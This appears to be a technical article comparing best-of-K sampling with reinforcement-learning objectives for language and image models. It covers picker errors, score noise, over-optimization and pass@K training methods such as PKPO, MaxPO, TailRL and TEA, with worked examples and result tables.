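| High | High | Both the outputs and their quality vary, and best-of-K and worst-of-K show which end of the distribution matters |

If the scorer always gives the same output the same reward, zero entropy over whole outputs guarantees zero reward variance, and low entropy limits the variance. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an entropy H below 0.69 nats, the variance can't exceed e^(−H)(1 − e^(−H)), which is 0.086 at H = 0.1.

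Long outputs rarely come near this limit. Even the lowest entropy in Jin and colleagues' table, 0.024 nats per token, adds up to 24 nats over 1,000 tokens. A sharp fall in token entropy is therefore a reason to check whether best-of-K has fallen too, but it doesn't prove that extra tries have stopped helping.

Neither variance nor entropy can rank training methods, because a generator can score higher on either one without becoming more useful. Starting each answer with one of a hundred greetings, chosen at random, adds 4.6 nats of whole-output entropy and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. If a generator that always succeeds started failing half the time, its reward variance would rise from zero to the maximum of 0.25.

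## What is best-of-K worth when the best sample must be found?

Best-of-K assumes a picker that always finds the highest-reward output among the K. Users have such a picker only if they can check outputs reliably, as with a full set of tests for a program. Otherwise they have to use a picker that makes mistakes, and something other than that picker has to judge how good the chosen output is. If the same model both picks and judges, outputs that it overrates will count as successes.

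### How much do picker errors cost?

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) works this out for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose the picker approves a wrong answer with probability α and rejects a correct one with probability β, and the user takes any approved answer. If the generator is correct with probability p, the share of approved answers that are correct is

p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

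Once K is large enough that the picker nearly always approves at least one sample, the accuracy of the choice equals this share, and drawing more samples can't raise it.

Suppose a picker rejects 10% of correct answers and approves 10% of wrong ones. On a prompt that the generator solves half the time, 90% of approved answers are correct. On a prompt that it solves 5% of the time, only 32% are, because there are 19 wrong answers for every correct one. Yet pass@32 on the harder prompt, the chance that at least one of 32 samples is correct, is 0.81. Picker errors therefore reduce the accuracy of approved answers most on hard prompts, which also contribute most of the gain at large K.

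*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured this loss on school-level maths problems, using a model of about a billion parameters and flipping some of a perfect checker's verdicts.

| How one of 32 answers is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 0.772 |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 |
| Majority vote, no checker | 0.455 |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts flipped | 0.287 |
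| Checker with 50% of verdicts flipped | 0.211 |
| No selection | 0.209 |

Flipping one in ten of the checker's verdicts removed 43% of the gain from selection. With three in ten flipped, selecting with the checker did worse than taking a majority vote.

A picker also has to tell apart outputs for the same prompt, and its average accuracy may not show whether it can. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), four outputs have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A scorer that gives all four the same top mark is roughly right about the prompt as a whole. But it can only pick among them at random, so the expected quality of its pick is 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best output.

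### How many base images is one trained image worth?

Bhatnagar used separate pickers and judges to compare Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its public FlowGRPO checkpoint. Of the 398 new prompts, 258 contained harder combinations of objects that the training reward could detect, and 140 contained everyday objects that it couldn't.

The main picker was the vision-language model InternVL3.5-8B, which answered one yes/no question about whether the image showed what the prompt described. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both passed it. One was another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions. The other used an object detector and a colour classifier.

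Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the base model's guidance scale, the budget of 16 images and a single main test. Three people who hadn't helped design the study also labelled images, without being told which model had made them.

Bhatnagar's exchange rate is the smallest number of base-model images per prompt at which the picker's choice is as accurate as one image from the trained model. It can be a fraction because it is interpolated between whole numbers.

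| Images and picker | Correct, by both judges | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| One base image | 41.2% | – |
| Best of 16 base images, PickScore | 46.5% | over 32 |
| Best of 16 base images, CLIPScore | 47.2% | over 32 |
| Best of 16 base images, InternVL3.5-8B | 58.8% | over 32 |
| Best of 16 base images, perfect picker | 75.6% | 7.5 |
| One trained-model image | 68.0% | – |
| Best of 16 trained-model images, InternVL3.5-8B | 77.8% | – |

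With a perfect picker, the best of about 7.5 images from the base model matched one image from the trained model. None of the practical pickers matched the trained model, even with 32 images. With 16 images, InternVL3.5-8B achieved about half of a perfect picker's gain, and doubling the number to 32 raised its accuracy only to 60.3%. Wang and Ying's comparison, in which the reward itself picked the image, corresponds to the perfect-picker row.

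In the test fixed in advance, the best of 16 base images, as selected by InternVL3.5-8B, was 9.3 points behind one trained image (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). The gap was smaller, at 5.5 points, when people judged one chosen base image and one trained image for every prompt. Bhatnagar added this check after seeing the main result, and the gap was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. A second check, planned before a new random set of images was drawn, found a gap of 6.5 points (interval 2.0 to 11.1). This is good evidence that the gap is real, though both checks used the same prompts.

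### Position prompts

Almost all of the gap came from the 79 prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. In a further check, people looked through up to eight base images per prompt until they found a correct one.

| Prompts | A correct image among the base images | One trained image correct |
|---|---|---|
| Position (79) | 52%, with 8 images | 92% |
| No position (319) | 76%, with 3 images | 76% |

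The base model usually gets the layout wrong, so many position prompts have no correct image to pick. On the other prompts, three base-model images were enough for a person's pick to match the trained model. The exchange rate of 7.5 averages these two cases, so it would change with the share of position prompts in the test. This check may slightly favour the base model, because one person saw its images for a prompt one after another.

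The same check showed that the "perfect" picker was perfect only according to the automatic judges. People found its choice among eight base images correct for 69.8% of all prompts, but when they looked through all eight themselves, they found a correct one for 79.1%.

Bhatnagar also counted the prompts that only one model could solve, using up to 128 tries per model and checking the results by hand. The trained model alone solved 20 prompts, and the base model alone solved 3. Most of the maths experiments showed the reverse pattern. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of the 20, but only about one image in several hundred was correct. The totals depend on how strictly one judges the colours and counts in the images. Under clearer rules agreed later, they were 20 and 5.

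### Why the two judges erred in opposite directions

On the images from the first human check, the detector judge measured a gap about twice as large as the one people saw, and the vision-language judge measured none. Comparing their verdicts with the human labels shows where each judge erred.

| | Detector judge | Vision-language judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct best-of-16 images passed | 78.9% | 95.0% |
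| Correct trained-model images passed | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Wrong best-of-16 images passed | 13.6% | 34.7% |
| Wrong trained-model images passed | 9.4% | 18.8% |
| Best-of-16 minus trained model | −10.8 points | +0.5 points |
| The same difference, judged by people | −5.5 points | −5.5 points |

The detector judge missed a larger share of the base model's correct images than of the trained model's, mostly on prompts with colours. The judge used the same colour classifier as the training reward, so the trained model had learned to produce colours that this classifier recognises. This explains only part of the difference, because when Bhatnagar substituted a classifier trained elsewhere, the judge still passed a larger share of the trained model's correct images on those prompts, by 20.6 points in one human check and 12.6 in the other. Training may have favoured colours that are easy for any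 such classifier to recognise.

The vision-language judge was equally good at recognising correct images from both models, but it passed far more of the wrong best-of-16 images. A similar model had already ranked each of those above 15 others, so the remaining mistakes tended to be ones that such models miss. A judge that is accurate on random images can therefore be much less accurate on selected ones. Two replacement judges, one from another model family and one four times as large, still passed about a third of the wrong best-of-16 images.

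The judge should therefore be a different kind of measure from both the training reward and the picker. If no such judge exists, people need to check the selected images, as they did here.

A stronger picker may narrow the gap. When a 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 picked the images, human judges put best-of-16 only 2.3 points behind, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the improvement over the smaller picker may also be due to chance, because the automatic judges rated the larger picker less than one point better on average across all possible sets of 16 images.

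Some tasks have a good way to pick the best sample. When a prompt asked for written text, text-recognition software could compare the text in each image with the request. With this method, the image picked from 5.6 base-model images matched one image from a model trained on text rendering, although only the vision-language judge assessed the results.

### Training once or sampling every time

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute up front, but best-of-K takes more compute on every prompt. Generating one image took 1.75 seconds on an A100 graphics processor with either model, and the picker added 0.04 seconds per image. Best-of-16 therefore took 28.7 seconds per prompt, 16.4 times as long as generating one image with the trained model.

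| Training cost | Prompts served before training is cheaper than best-of-16 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 GPU-hours | about 134,000 |
| 2,000 GPU-hours | about 267,000 |

The owner of the FlowGRPO code said that training took about 2,000 GPU-hours. A newer method reportedly reaches a similar GenEval score after about 90 hours on faster H100 processors, which would lower the break-even point to about 36,000 prompts.

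These figures assume 16 images per prompt. Four might be enough for prompts that don't specify positions, given a very good picker. In that case, 1,000 GPU-hours of training would save compute overall only after about 665,000 prompts. For a service with many position prompts, the compute comparison hardly matters, because best-of-16 uses more compute and gives worse images.

### A noisy score inflates the maximum

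Errors in the score also distort best-of-K. Suppose every output is truly worth 0.5, but the scorer adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean score is still 0.5, because the errors cancel out. But taking the maximum favours outputs with positive errors, so the highest of 16 scores averages 0.5 + 1.77 × 0.1, or about 0.68, even though the output the user gets is still worth 0.5.

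The inflation grows slowly with K. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that the expected maximum of K normal draws is at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations above the mean, and approaches this bound for very large K.

If the outputs also differ in true quality, the score overstates the chosen output but selection still helps. Let σ be the standard deviation of true quality and τ that of the noise, both normal and independent. The expected top score is then the mean plus c_K √(σ² + τ²), while the true quality of the chosen output is the mean plus only c_K σ² / √(σ² + τ²). With a mean of 0.5 and K = 16:

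| σ (true quality) | τ (noise) | Best-of-16 score | True quality of the choice | Perfect picker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.677 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.677 |

The generators in the top two rows have the same mean score, score variance and best-of-16 score, but extra tries help with only one of them. Scoring the chosen output again would distinguish them if the new score's errors were independent of the first's. Rerunning the same deterministic scorer would only repeat the original error.

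### Separating score noise from real differences

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, had to separate these two kinds of variance because their scores were averages over randomly sampled answers. Their generator writes system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a user's question. A system prompt's reward is the share of questions that a second, fixed model answers correctly when given it. Because that model's answers are sampled, two equally good system prompts usually get different scores.

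For N system prompts tested on one question with M answers each, let pₙ be the true success rate under system prompt n and p̄ the average of these rates. The expected variance of the measured scores is

((N − 1)/N²) · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The left-hand term is noise from sampling the answers, and it shrinks as M grows. The other term is the real difference between system prompts, which extra sampling does not remove. To estimate this difference, Gao and colleagues calculated the noise from the observed success rates and subtracted it from the measured variance.

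The noise can be large. One of their training set-ups compared 16 system prompts on 30 competition maths problems, with one answer per problem. If every prompt had a 0.5 success rate on every problem, each score would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of the 16 would score about 0.66 by chance. Noise alone would give the 16 scores an expected variance of 0.0078. A measured variance of 0.0100 would then leave only 0.0022 for real differences between prompts, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.05.

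On the maths problems, the noise was larger than the real differences, and training on all 30 problems didn't improve the generator. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the real differences were larger, and training improved the generator. High variance in measured scores therefore doesn't show that a generator's outputs differ in quality, or that choosing among them would help.

The same correction works for any noisy scorer that can score each output several times. The variance among repeated scores for one output, divided by the number of repeats, estimates the noise in that output's average score. Subtracting this estimate from the variance among the outputs' average scores leaves the variance that comes from the generator. Repeated scoring can't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

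### When a larger K makes the choice worse

If the picker is biased, increasing K can make the chosen output worse while its score keeps rising, because a larger set of outputs is more likely to include one that the picker scores far too high. This is called over-optimization, or reward hacking.

When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE in 2020, quality peaked early. Their learned reward models were also biased. When people edited summaries to improve them and made them shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher about 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of thousands of summaries could therefore favour ones that are too long.

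Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe when this happens. They use the same weighted average as for best-of-K, but sort the outputs by the picker's score and replace r(u) with Q(u), the average true quality of outputs at position u. A larger K moves weight towards the top of the picker's ranking, so the true quality of the chosen output can fall only if Q falls somewhere, that is, if some higher-scoring outputs are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

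Whether Q falls at the top depends on how common extreme errors are.

| Errors in the picker's score | True quality of the choice at very large K |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches the best possible |
| Laplace, with somewhat more extreme errors | Levels off below the best possible |
| Student-t, with many more extreme errors | Returns to that of a random output |
| Normal, but most variable for poor outputs | Can be worse than a random output |

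The top three rows assume that true quality has an upper limit and that errors don't depend on quality. With Student-t errors, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a good output, so it is almost no evidence of quality. The last row resembles the case Yano and Ishibashi describe, in which incorrect answers are chosen because their scores vary more.

Gui and colleagues then tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on programming problems. One reward model did best at K = 2 and had lost 5.9 points of accuracy by K = 32. With three others, accuracy was highest at K = 1, where the program is picked at random, and was 7.6 to 17.1 points lower at K = 32. One of those three had 340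 billion parameters, so size alone didn't prevent these losses.

Over-optimization was also minor in Bhatnagar's image experiment. Across all prompts, accuracy with InternVL3.5-8B was still rising at K = 32. On prompts with new objects, it peaked at K = 20 and had fallen by only 0.6 points at K = 32.

A developer can check for the problem using a set of answers whose correctness is known. Gui and colleagues used half of their prompts to find reward models whose top-scoring answers were worse than average, and to choose a smaller K for them. On the other half, the smaller K raised accuracy in the six problem cases by about 9 points compared with K = 32. The spread of the top scores, which can be measured without known answers, was no better than chance at predicting where a smaller K would help.

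The check covers K only up to the number of answers in the set, because a larger search can find rare, badly overrated outputs that a small set will usually miss.

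## What changes when training aims at best-of-K?

Training on best-of-K usually raises best-of-K but often lowers mean reward. When two methods have different training objectives, which one ranks higher therefore depends partly on the metric.

Walder and Karkhanis give a simple example. A generator outputs a number that varies randomly around an adjustable target, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is the square of the number, except that anything above 1 scores zero. With one try, the best target is safely below 1. It moves closer to 1 with eight tries, because an overshoot does little harm as long as another try lands just under 1.

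| Target | Mean reward | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 (best for one try) | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 0.96 (best for eight tries) | 0.54 | 0.94 |

Both generators are as good as they can be at their own objective, and each loses on the other's.

### Credit for raising the maximum

Training on mean reward gives each output a credit equal to its reward minus the group's average. For best-of-K, an output matters only through its effect on the highest reward in a group of K. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, derive the matching rule. Suppose the training program has drawn n outputs for a prompt, with n larger than K. Then

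credit of an output = average best reward of the groups of K that contain it − average best reward of the groups of K that don't

The part before the minus sign comes from the gradient of best-of-K, the direction in which small changes to the model's weights raise best-of-K fastest. In that gradient, every member of a group is credited with the group's highest reward. The part after the minus sign doesn't depend on the output being credited, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible outputs always add up to 1. Subtracting it can, however, make the update much less noisy.

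Suppose four outputs score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and K = 2. The pairs that include the 0.5 output have best rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.63. The pairs without it have best rewards of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.70. The 0.5 output's credit is the first average minus the second, or −0.07. The last two columns show the credits from PKPO and TailRL, two methods described below.

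| Reward | Reward minus group mean | Best-of-2 credit | PKPO, K = 2 | TailRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.35 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.07 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.07 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| 0.9 | +0.45 | +0.47 | 0.60 | +0.37 |

The output that scored 0.5 is above average, so training on the mean makes it more likely, but training on best-of-2 makes it less likely. The two lowest-scoring outputs get the same best-of-2 credit because neither is the best of a pair with any of the remaining outputs, and the pair they form counts equally for both.

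With rewards of 0 or 1, the rule also changes which prompts affect training. If three of four outputs are correct, every pair contains a correct one, so all the best-of-2 credits are zero. Training on the mean would still give each correct output a credit of +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75.

### One K or all of them

Walder and Karkhanis introduced PKPO (Pass-at-k Policy Optimization) in May 2025. It credits an output with the average amount by which it beats the best of K − 1 others. This gives the right update on average, but the credits are never negative, so training raises the probability of even poor outputs or leaves it unchanged, which adds noise. In June 2026, Takashiro and colleagues introduced MaxPO, which subtracts a further term to get the rule above, in which the credits always add up to zero. They also show that several rules that other researchers derived separately differ from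 MaxPO only in how they scale the credits.

*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, October 2025) adapts best-of-K training to reused outputs. Training programs often make several updates from one batch of outputs, so after the first update the outputs come from a slightly older version of the generator. The usual correction multiplies an output's credit by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For a group of K outputs, the correction is a product of K ratios, and calculating it for every group takes too long. Bagirov and colleagues assume that each ratio is close to 1 and replace the product with 1 plus the sum of the ratios' differences from 1.

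All three methods require choosing K. TailRL, which Ramasubramanian and colleagues introduced in September 2026, combines every K. It builds on MaxRL, an earlier method for rewards of 0 or 1 that maximises the logarithm of the success probability p. That logarithm can be written as a series:

ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the gradient of ln p is the sum of the pass@k gradients, each multiplied by 1/k. TailRL extends this to graded rewards by treating every reward level as a pass mark and averaging the logarithm over all of them. Its gradient is therefore the sum of the best-of-k gradients with weights 1/k. (QUPO, the image method described earlier, also mixes several values of k, but with different weights.)

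At each reward level, TailRL divides one unit of credit equally among the outputs that exceed it. In the example, all four outputs share the credit for levels up to 0.1, and the best output gets all the credit between 0.5 and 0.9. Subtracting the average of the four totals from each total gives the last column of the table. With N outputs, the sum over k stops at N, or at N − 1 after this subtraction, so drawing more outputs changes the objective as well as reducing noise.

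The next table shows how much weight each objective puts on raising the chance of exceeding a given reward level.

| Current chance of exceeding the level | Mean reward | Best-of-8 | TailRL, N = 16 | TailRL, unlimited N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | under 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.5 | 14.9 | 100 |

Best-of-8 training puts almost no weight on reward levels that outputs already reach half the time. TailRL also favours rare levels but always keeps some weight on common ones, so it should give up less mean reward. In an experiment that fits this expectation, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained models to draw a box around an object in a photograph, using overlap with the correct box as the reward. With the same training compute, PKPO matched TailRL at best-of-1024 but had a lower mean reward.

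### Results on maths and code

Walder and Karkhanis trained two models on maths and two on programming, drawing 16 outputs per prompt and repeating each run with three seeds. Compared with training on the mean reward, PKPO with K = 8 lowered pass@1 and raised pass@16 in all four cases.

| Model and task | Pass@1, trained on mean | Pass@1, trained on K = 8 | Pass@16, trained on mean | Pass@16, trained on K = 8 |
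|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, maths | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, maths | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

The gains at pass@16 are large compared with their standard errors of about one point, but I wouldn't put much weight on small differences between values of K. Each extra try should add less than the one before, yet in the full results Llama's coding score after training on the mean rises by 0.07 points from one try to two and by 1.77 from two to four. That couldn't happen if the scores were all calculated from a single set of outputs.

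In one experiment, Walder and Karkhanis avoided the loss at pass@1 by training with K = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to K = 1. The final model also had a higher pass@K at every K above 1 that they tested.

Takashiro and colleagues tested whether removing PKPO's noise helps. They trained two models on maths problems, using K = 2 and eight outputs per prompt, then drew 1,024 answers to each test problem. They averaged the scores over five benchmarks.

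| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 40.7 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| | PKPO | 37.2 | 51.4 | 70.6 |
| | MaxPO | 39.9 | 56.2 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GRPO | 22.4 | 38.2 | 62.1 |
| | PKPO | 20.1 | 37.1 | 63.5 |
| | MaxPO | 21.8 | 38.7 | 65.0 |

MaxPO's pass@256 is 3.7 points higher than PKPO's on the Qwen model (a relative gain of 5.2%) and 1.5 points higher on the Llama model (2.4%). MaxPO also beats PKPO at pass@1, so better credit assignment for the same objective improved both measures. GRPO has the highest pass@1 on both models, but MaxPO overtakes it at pass@2 on Qwen and pass@4 on Llama. Raising the training K from 2 to 4 lowered pass@1 further and raised pass@256.

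At the end of training, the estimated noise in the Llama model's updates was 77.4% lower with MaxPO than with PKPO, averaged over three seeds. The pass@K scores have no error bars, so the 1.5-point gain in particular could be partly due to the choice of seed. However, Bagirov and colleagues found a similar advantage over PKPO's rule. On each of five programming benchmarks, a version of best-of-K training with centred and rescaled credits scored higher at best-of-128.

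Bagirov and colleagues used their own method to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The table compares this method with ordinary training on the mean reward, using one pass through the data and three rounds of updates per batch for both.

| Training | CodeContests, mean | CodeContests, best-of-128 | LiveCodeBench, mean | LiveCodeBench, best-of-128 |
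|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Mean reward | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Best-of-K, reused outputs | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

Best-of-K training raised both mean reward and best-of-K reward above the base model's on all five benchmarks. Compared with training on mean reward, it scored 0.031 lower in mean reward on CodeContests but 0.017 higher at best-of-128. On LiveCodeBench, its advantage at best-of-128 was small enough that longer training on mean reward could erase it, since four passes through the data reached 0.627.

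### When copying the input is the safe choice

The difference was much larger in Ramasubramanian and colleagues' code experiment. They gave Qwen3-1.7B slow C++ programs written for programming competitions and asked for faster versions. The reward was zero if a rewrite failed any test and otherwise equal to its speedup, so returning the program unchanged earned 1. They measured running time in a simulator, which keeps timing noise from being mistaken for a speedup. Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster.

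The model was trained with TailRL, GRPO and RLOO, with 16 rewrites drawn per program. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group from each output's reward but, unlike GRPO, does not divide the result by the standard deviation.

| Training | Mean reward | Correct rewrites | Best-of-1024 speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | just below 1 | over 98% | 0.98 |
| RLOO | just below 1 | over 98% | 0.96 |
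| TailRL | 2.92 | lower | 7.7 |

The models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input. Their entropy fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and even the best of 1,024 samples was no faster than the original program.

For example, suppose 12 of 16 rewrites fail, three run at the original speed and one runs three times as fast.

| Rewrite | Reward | Reward minus group mean | TailRL credit |
|---|---|---|---|
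| Incorrect (12) | 0 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Same speed (3) | 1 | +0.63 | +0.06 |
| Three times as fast (1) | 3 | +2.63 | +2.06 |

Subtracting the mean gives the three unchanged programs a combined credit of 1.88, or 71% of the fast program's credit. Under TailRL, their combined credit is 9% of the fast program's. Many groups contain no fast program. If every input had the average rates, 71% of groups would contain none at the start of training, and copying would be the best behaviour to reinforce in those groups. Once nearly every output is a copy, the rewards in a group are all the same and training stops.

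Mean reward and best-of-1024 rank the methods the same way in this experiment. GRPO and RLOO had low mean reward, even though they were meant to maximise it, because they stopped exploring too early. Ranking by correctness gives a different order, and GRPO and RLOO would be the better choice if a wrong program did harm and nobody could test it. All the runs lasted one pass through the data, and TailRL was still improving when they ended. The experiment didn't include PKPO or MaxPO, so it doesn't show whether any objective that favours the upper tail would have avoided copying.

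In another experiment, they trained two vision-language models to click the right place in a screenshot. TailRL and RLOO had similar mean performance (pass@1), but TailRL needed only eight tries on the 3-billion-parameter model, and four on the 7-billion-parameter one, to match RLOO's pass@1024.

### Training for a K larger than the group

The rules so far need at least K outputs per prompt, which takes a lot of compute if users will draw hundreds. In May 2026, Li and colleagues turned their method of predicting best-of-K from the upper tail into a training objective called Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA). Its target is the predicted best-of-128, M + 2.69 × S, where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the top quarter of rewards. Only outputs in that quarter can receive credit, and the credit grows faster than the reward because an exceptional output raises both M and S. If rewards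 follow a normal curve, an output just inside the top quarter lowers the prediction because it reduces the spread, and only about the top 7% of outputs raise it, or about four of every 64 per prompt.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to follow instructions, with a larger model scoring its responses, and evaluated it on 250 new prompts with 256 responses each. They list two versions of GRPO, one without normalisation and one with it (GRPO-Z).

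| Training | Mean reward | Best-of-128 | Best-of-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.13 | 12.15 | 13.27 |
| GRPO-Z | 0.45 | 13.12 | 14.21 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 13.72 | 14.75 |

TEA is ahead on all three measures, but GRPO-Z achieves most of the same improvement over unnormalised GRPO (1.58 of 1.71 points in the mean and 0.93 of 1.48 at best-of-256). The gain that looks specific to TEA is about half a point over GRPO-Z at large K, with almost no difference in the mean. Training for best-of-K doesn't guarantee the highest best-of-K score, since the earlier methods with that aim that Li and colleagues tested all scored below GRPO-Z at best-of-256.

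The higher scores might only have come from weaknesses in the scoring model that training had exploited. To check this, Li and colleagues had a different language model compare the selected responses. At best-of-128, it chose TEA's response over GRPO's on 152 of 250 prompts, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It chose TEA's over GRPO-Z's on 136 of 250, a small enough majority that it could easily be due to chance.

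Training with far fewer outputs than the intended K seems to work. With 16 outputs per prompt, TEA beat unnormalised GRPO by 0.87 at best-of-512 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.21). But the K in the formula is best treated as an adjustable setting. Raising it from 128 to 512 reduced TEA's lead at best-of-512 from 1.52 to 0.46, probably because a larger K makes the credits depend more on a few noisy rewards.

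### Why pass@1 can fall

For rewards of 0 or 1, it isn't obvious why training on pass@K should hurt pass@1 at all. On a single prompt, anything that raises the success probability p raises both. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trace the conflict to the way training combines prompts. A prompt's pass@K gradient is its pass@1 gradient multiplied by

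K(1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹

At K = 8, this weight is about 5.6 for a prompt with p = 0.05 and 0.002 for one with p = 0.7. Training on pass@8 therefore concentrates on hard prompts. All prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that improves performance on hard prompts can reduce it on others.

Barakat and colleagues give each prompt an agreement score, which is positive if improving performance on that prompt also tends to raise average pass@1 and negative if it tends to lower average pass@1. A small step that raises pass@K lowers pass@1 exactly when the product of weight and agreement score, averaged over all prompts, is negative.

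Suppose 90% of prompts have p = 0.7 and an agreement of +1, while the other 10% have p = 0.05 and an agreement of −2. The unweighted average agreement is +0.7. The K = 2 weights reduce it to +0.16, which is still positive, so pass@1 and pass@K can both rise. The K = 8 weights make it −1.12, and pass@1 falls. If the hard prompts had positive agreement, no value of K would cause a conflict.

In February 2026, Barakat and colleagues looked for this conflict in two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Agreement was mostly negative on hard maths problems and mostly positive on easy ones, and the weighted average was negative for both models. However, they had left out problems of medium difficulty, which makes a conflict easier to find.

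Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 five times, each time with a different sample of 2,000 problems, and tested it on 500 others. The last column shows how closely the gradients of the two measures align, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
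| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, with a 95% interval of about half a point either way for each. The gradients were already in conflict at the first check, after 125 steps, when pass@1 had barely moved. This fits the explanation, though the experiment didn't test whether removing the conflicting prompts would prevent the loss. It is also a loss compared with the starting model, which is worse than merely gaining less than a model trained on the mean. (The theorem by Liu described earlier concerns the opposite trade, in which raising pass@1 makes some prompts harder.)

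### Hard problems

Putting more weight on hard prompts helps only if the generator sometimes solves them. When every output in a group fails, they all get zero credit whatever K is, as with GRPO.

In *POPE* (January 2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues tested pass@K training on problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never solved, even with up to 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Training on pass@K didn't increase the share of problems the model could solve within eight tries, and larger values of K did consistently worse than training on pass@1. Their explanation is that pass@K training mainly stops the model from becoming too narrow on problems it can already solve.

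Walder and Karkhanis found the opposite on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Both of their models improved on both measures.

| Model | Pass@1, trained on mean | Pass@1, trained on K = 8 | Pass@16, trained on mean | Pass@16, trained on K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

Training on the mean had stalled, so pass@1 had little room to fall. A difference in starting success rates may explain why pass@K training helped here but not in Qu and colleagues' test. Even the stalled Gemma run had produced a correct answer to 12% of its training puzzles at some point, which gave pass@K training some correct answers to reinforce. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only a guess.

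Partial credit can provide a training signal when full successes are extremely rare. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained small models to find the shortest path through a maze, starting from success rates between 0.01% and about 1%. A failed path earned some reward if it ended near the goal. TailRL learned even from the weakest starting models, where GRPO and RLOO did not improve reliably. The three methods did about equally well with the better starting models.

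Qu and colleagues' own method keeps the objective unchanged and makes success more likely during training by giving the model the beginning of a human-written solution to continue in some attempts. What the model learns carries over to the same problems without the hint. On competition maths, their best results were 58% at pass@1 and 83% at pass@16, compared with 48% and 77% for the base model.
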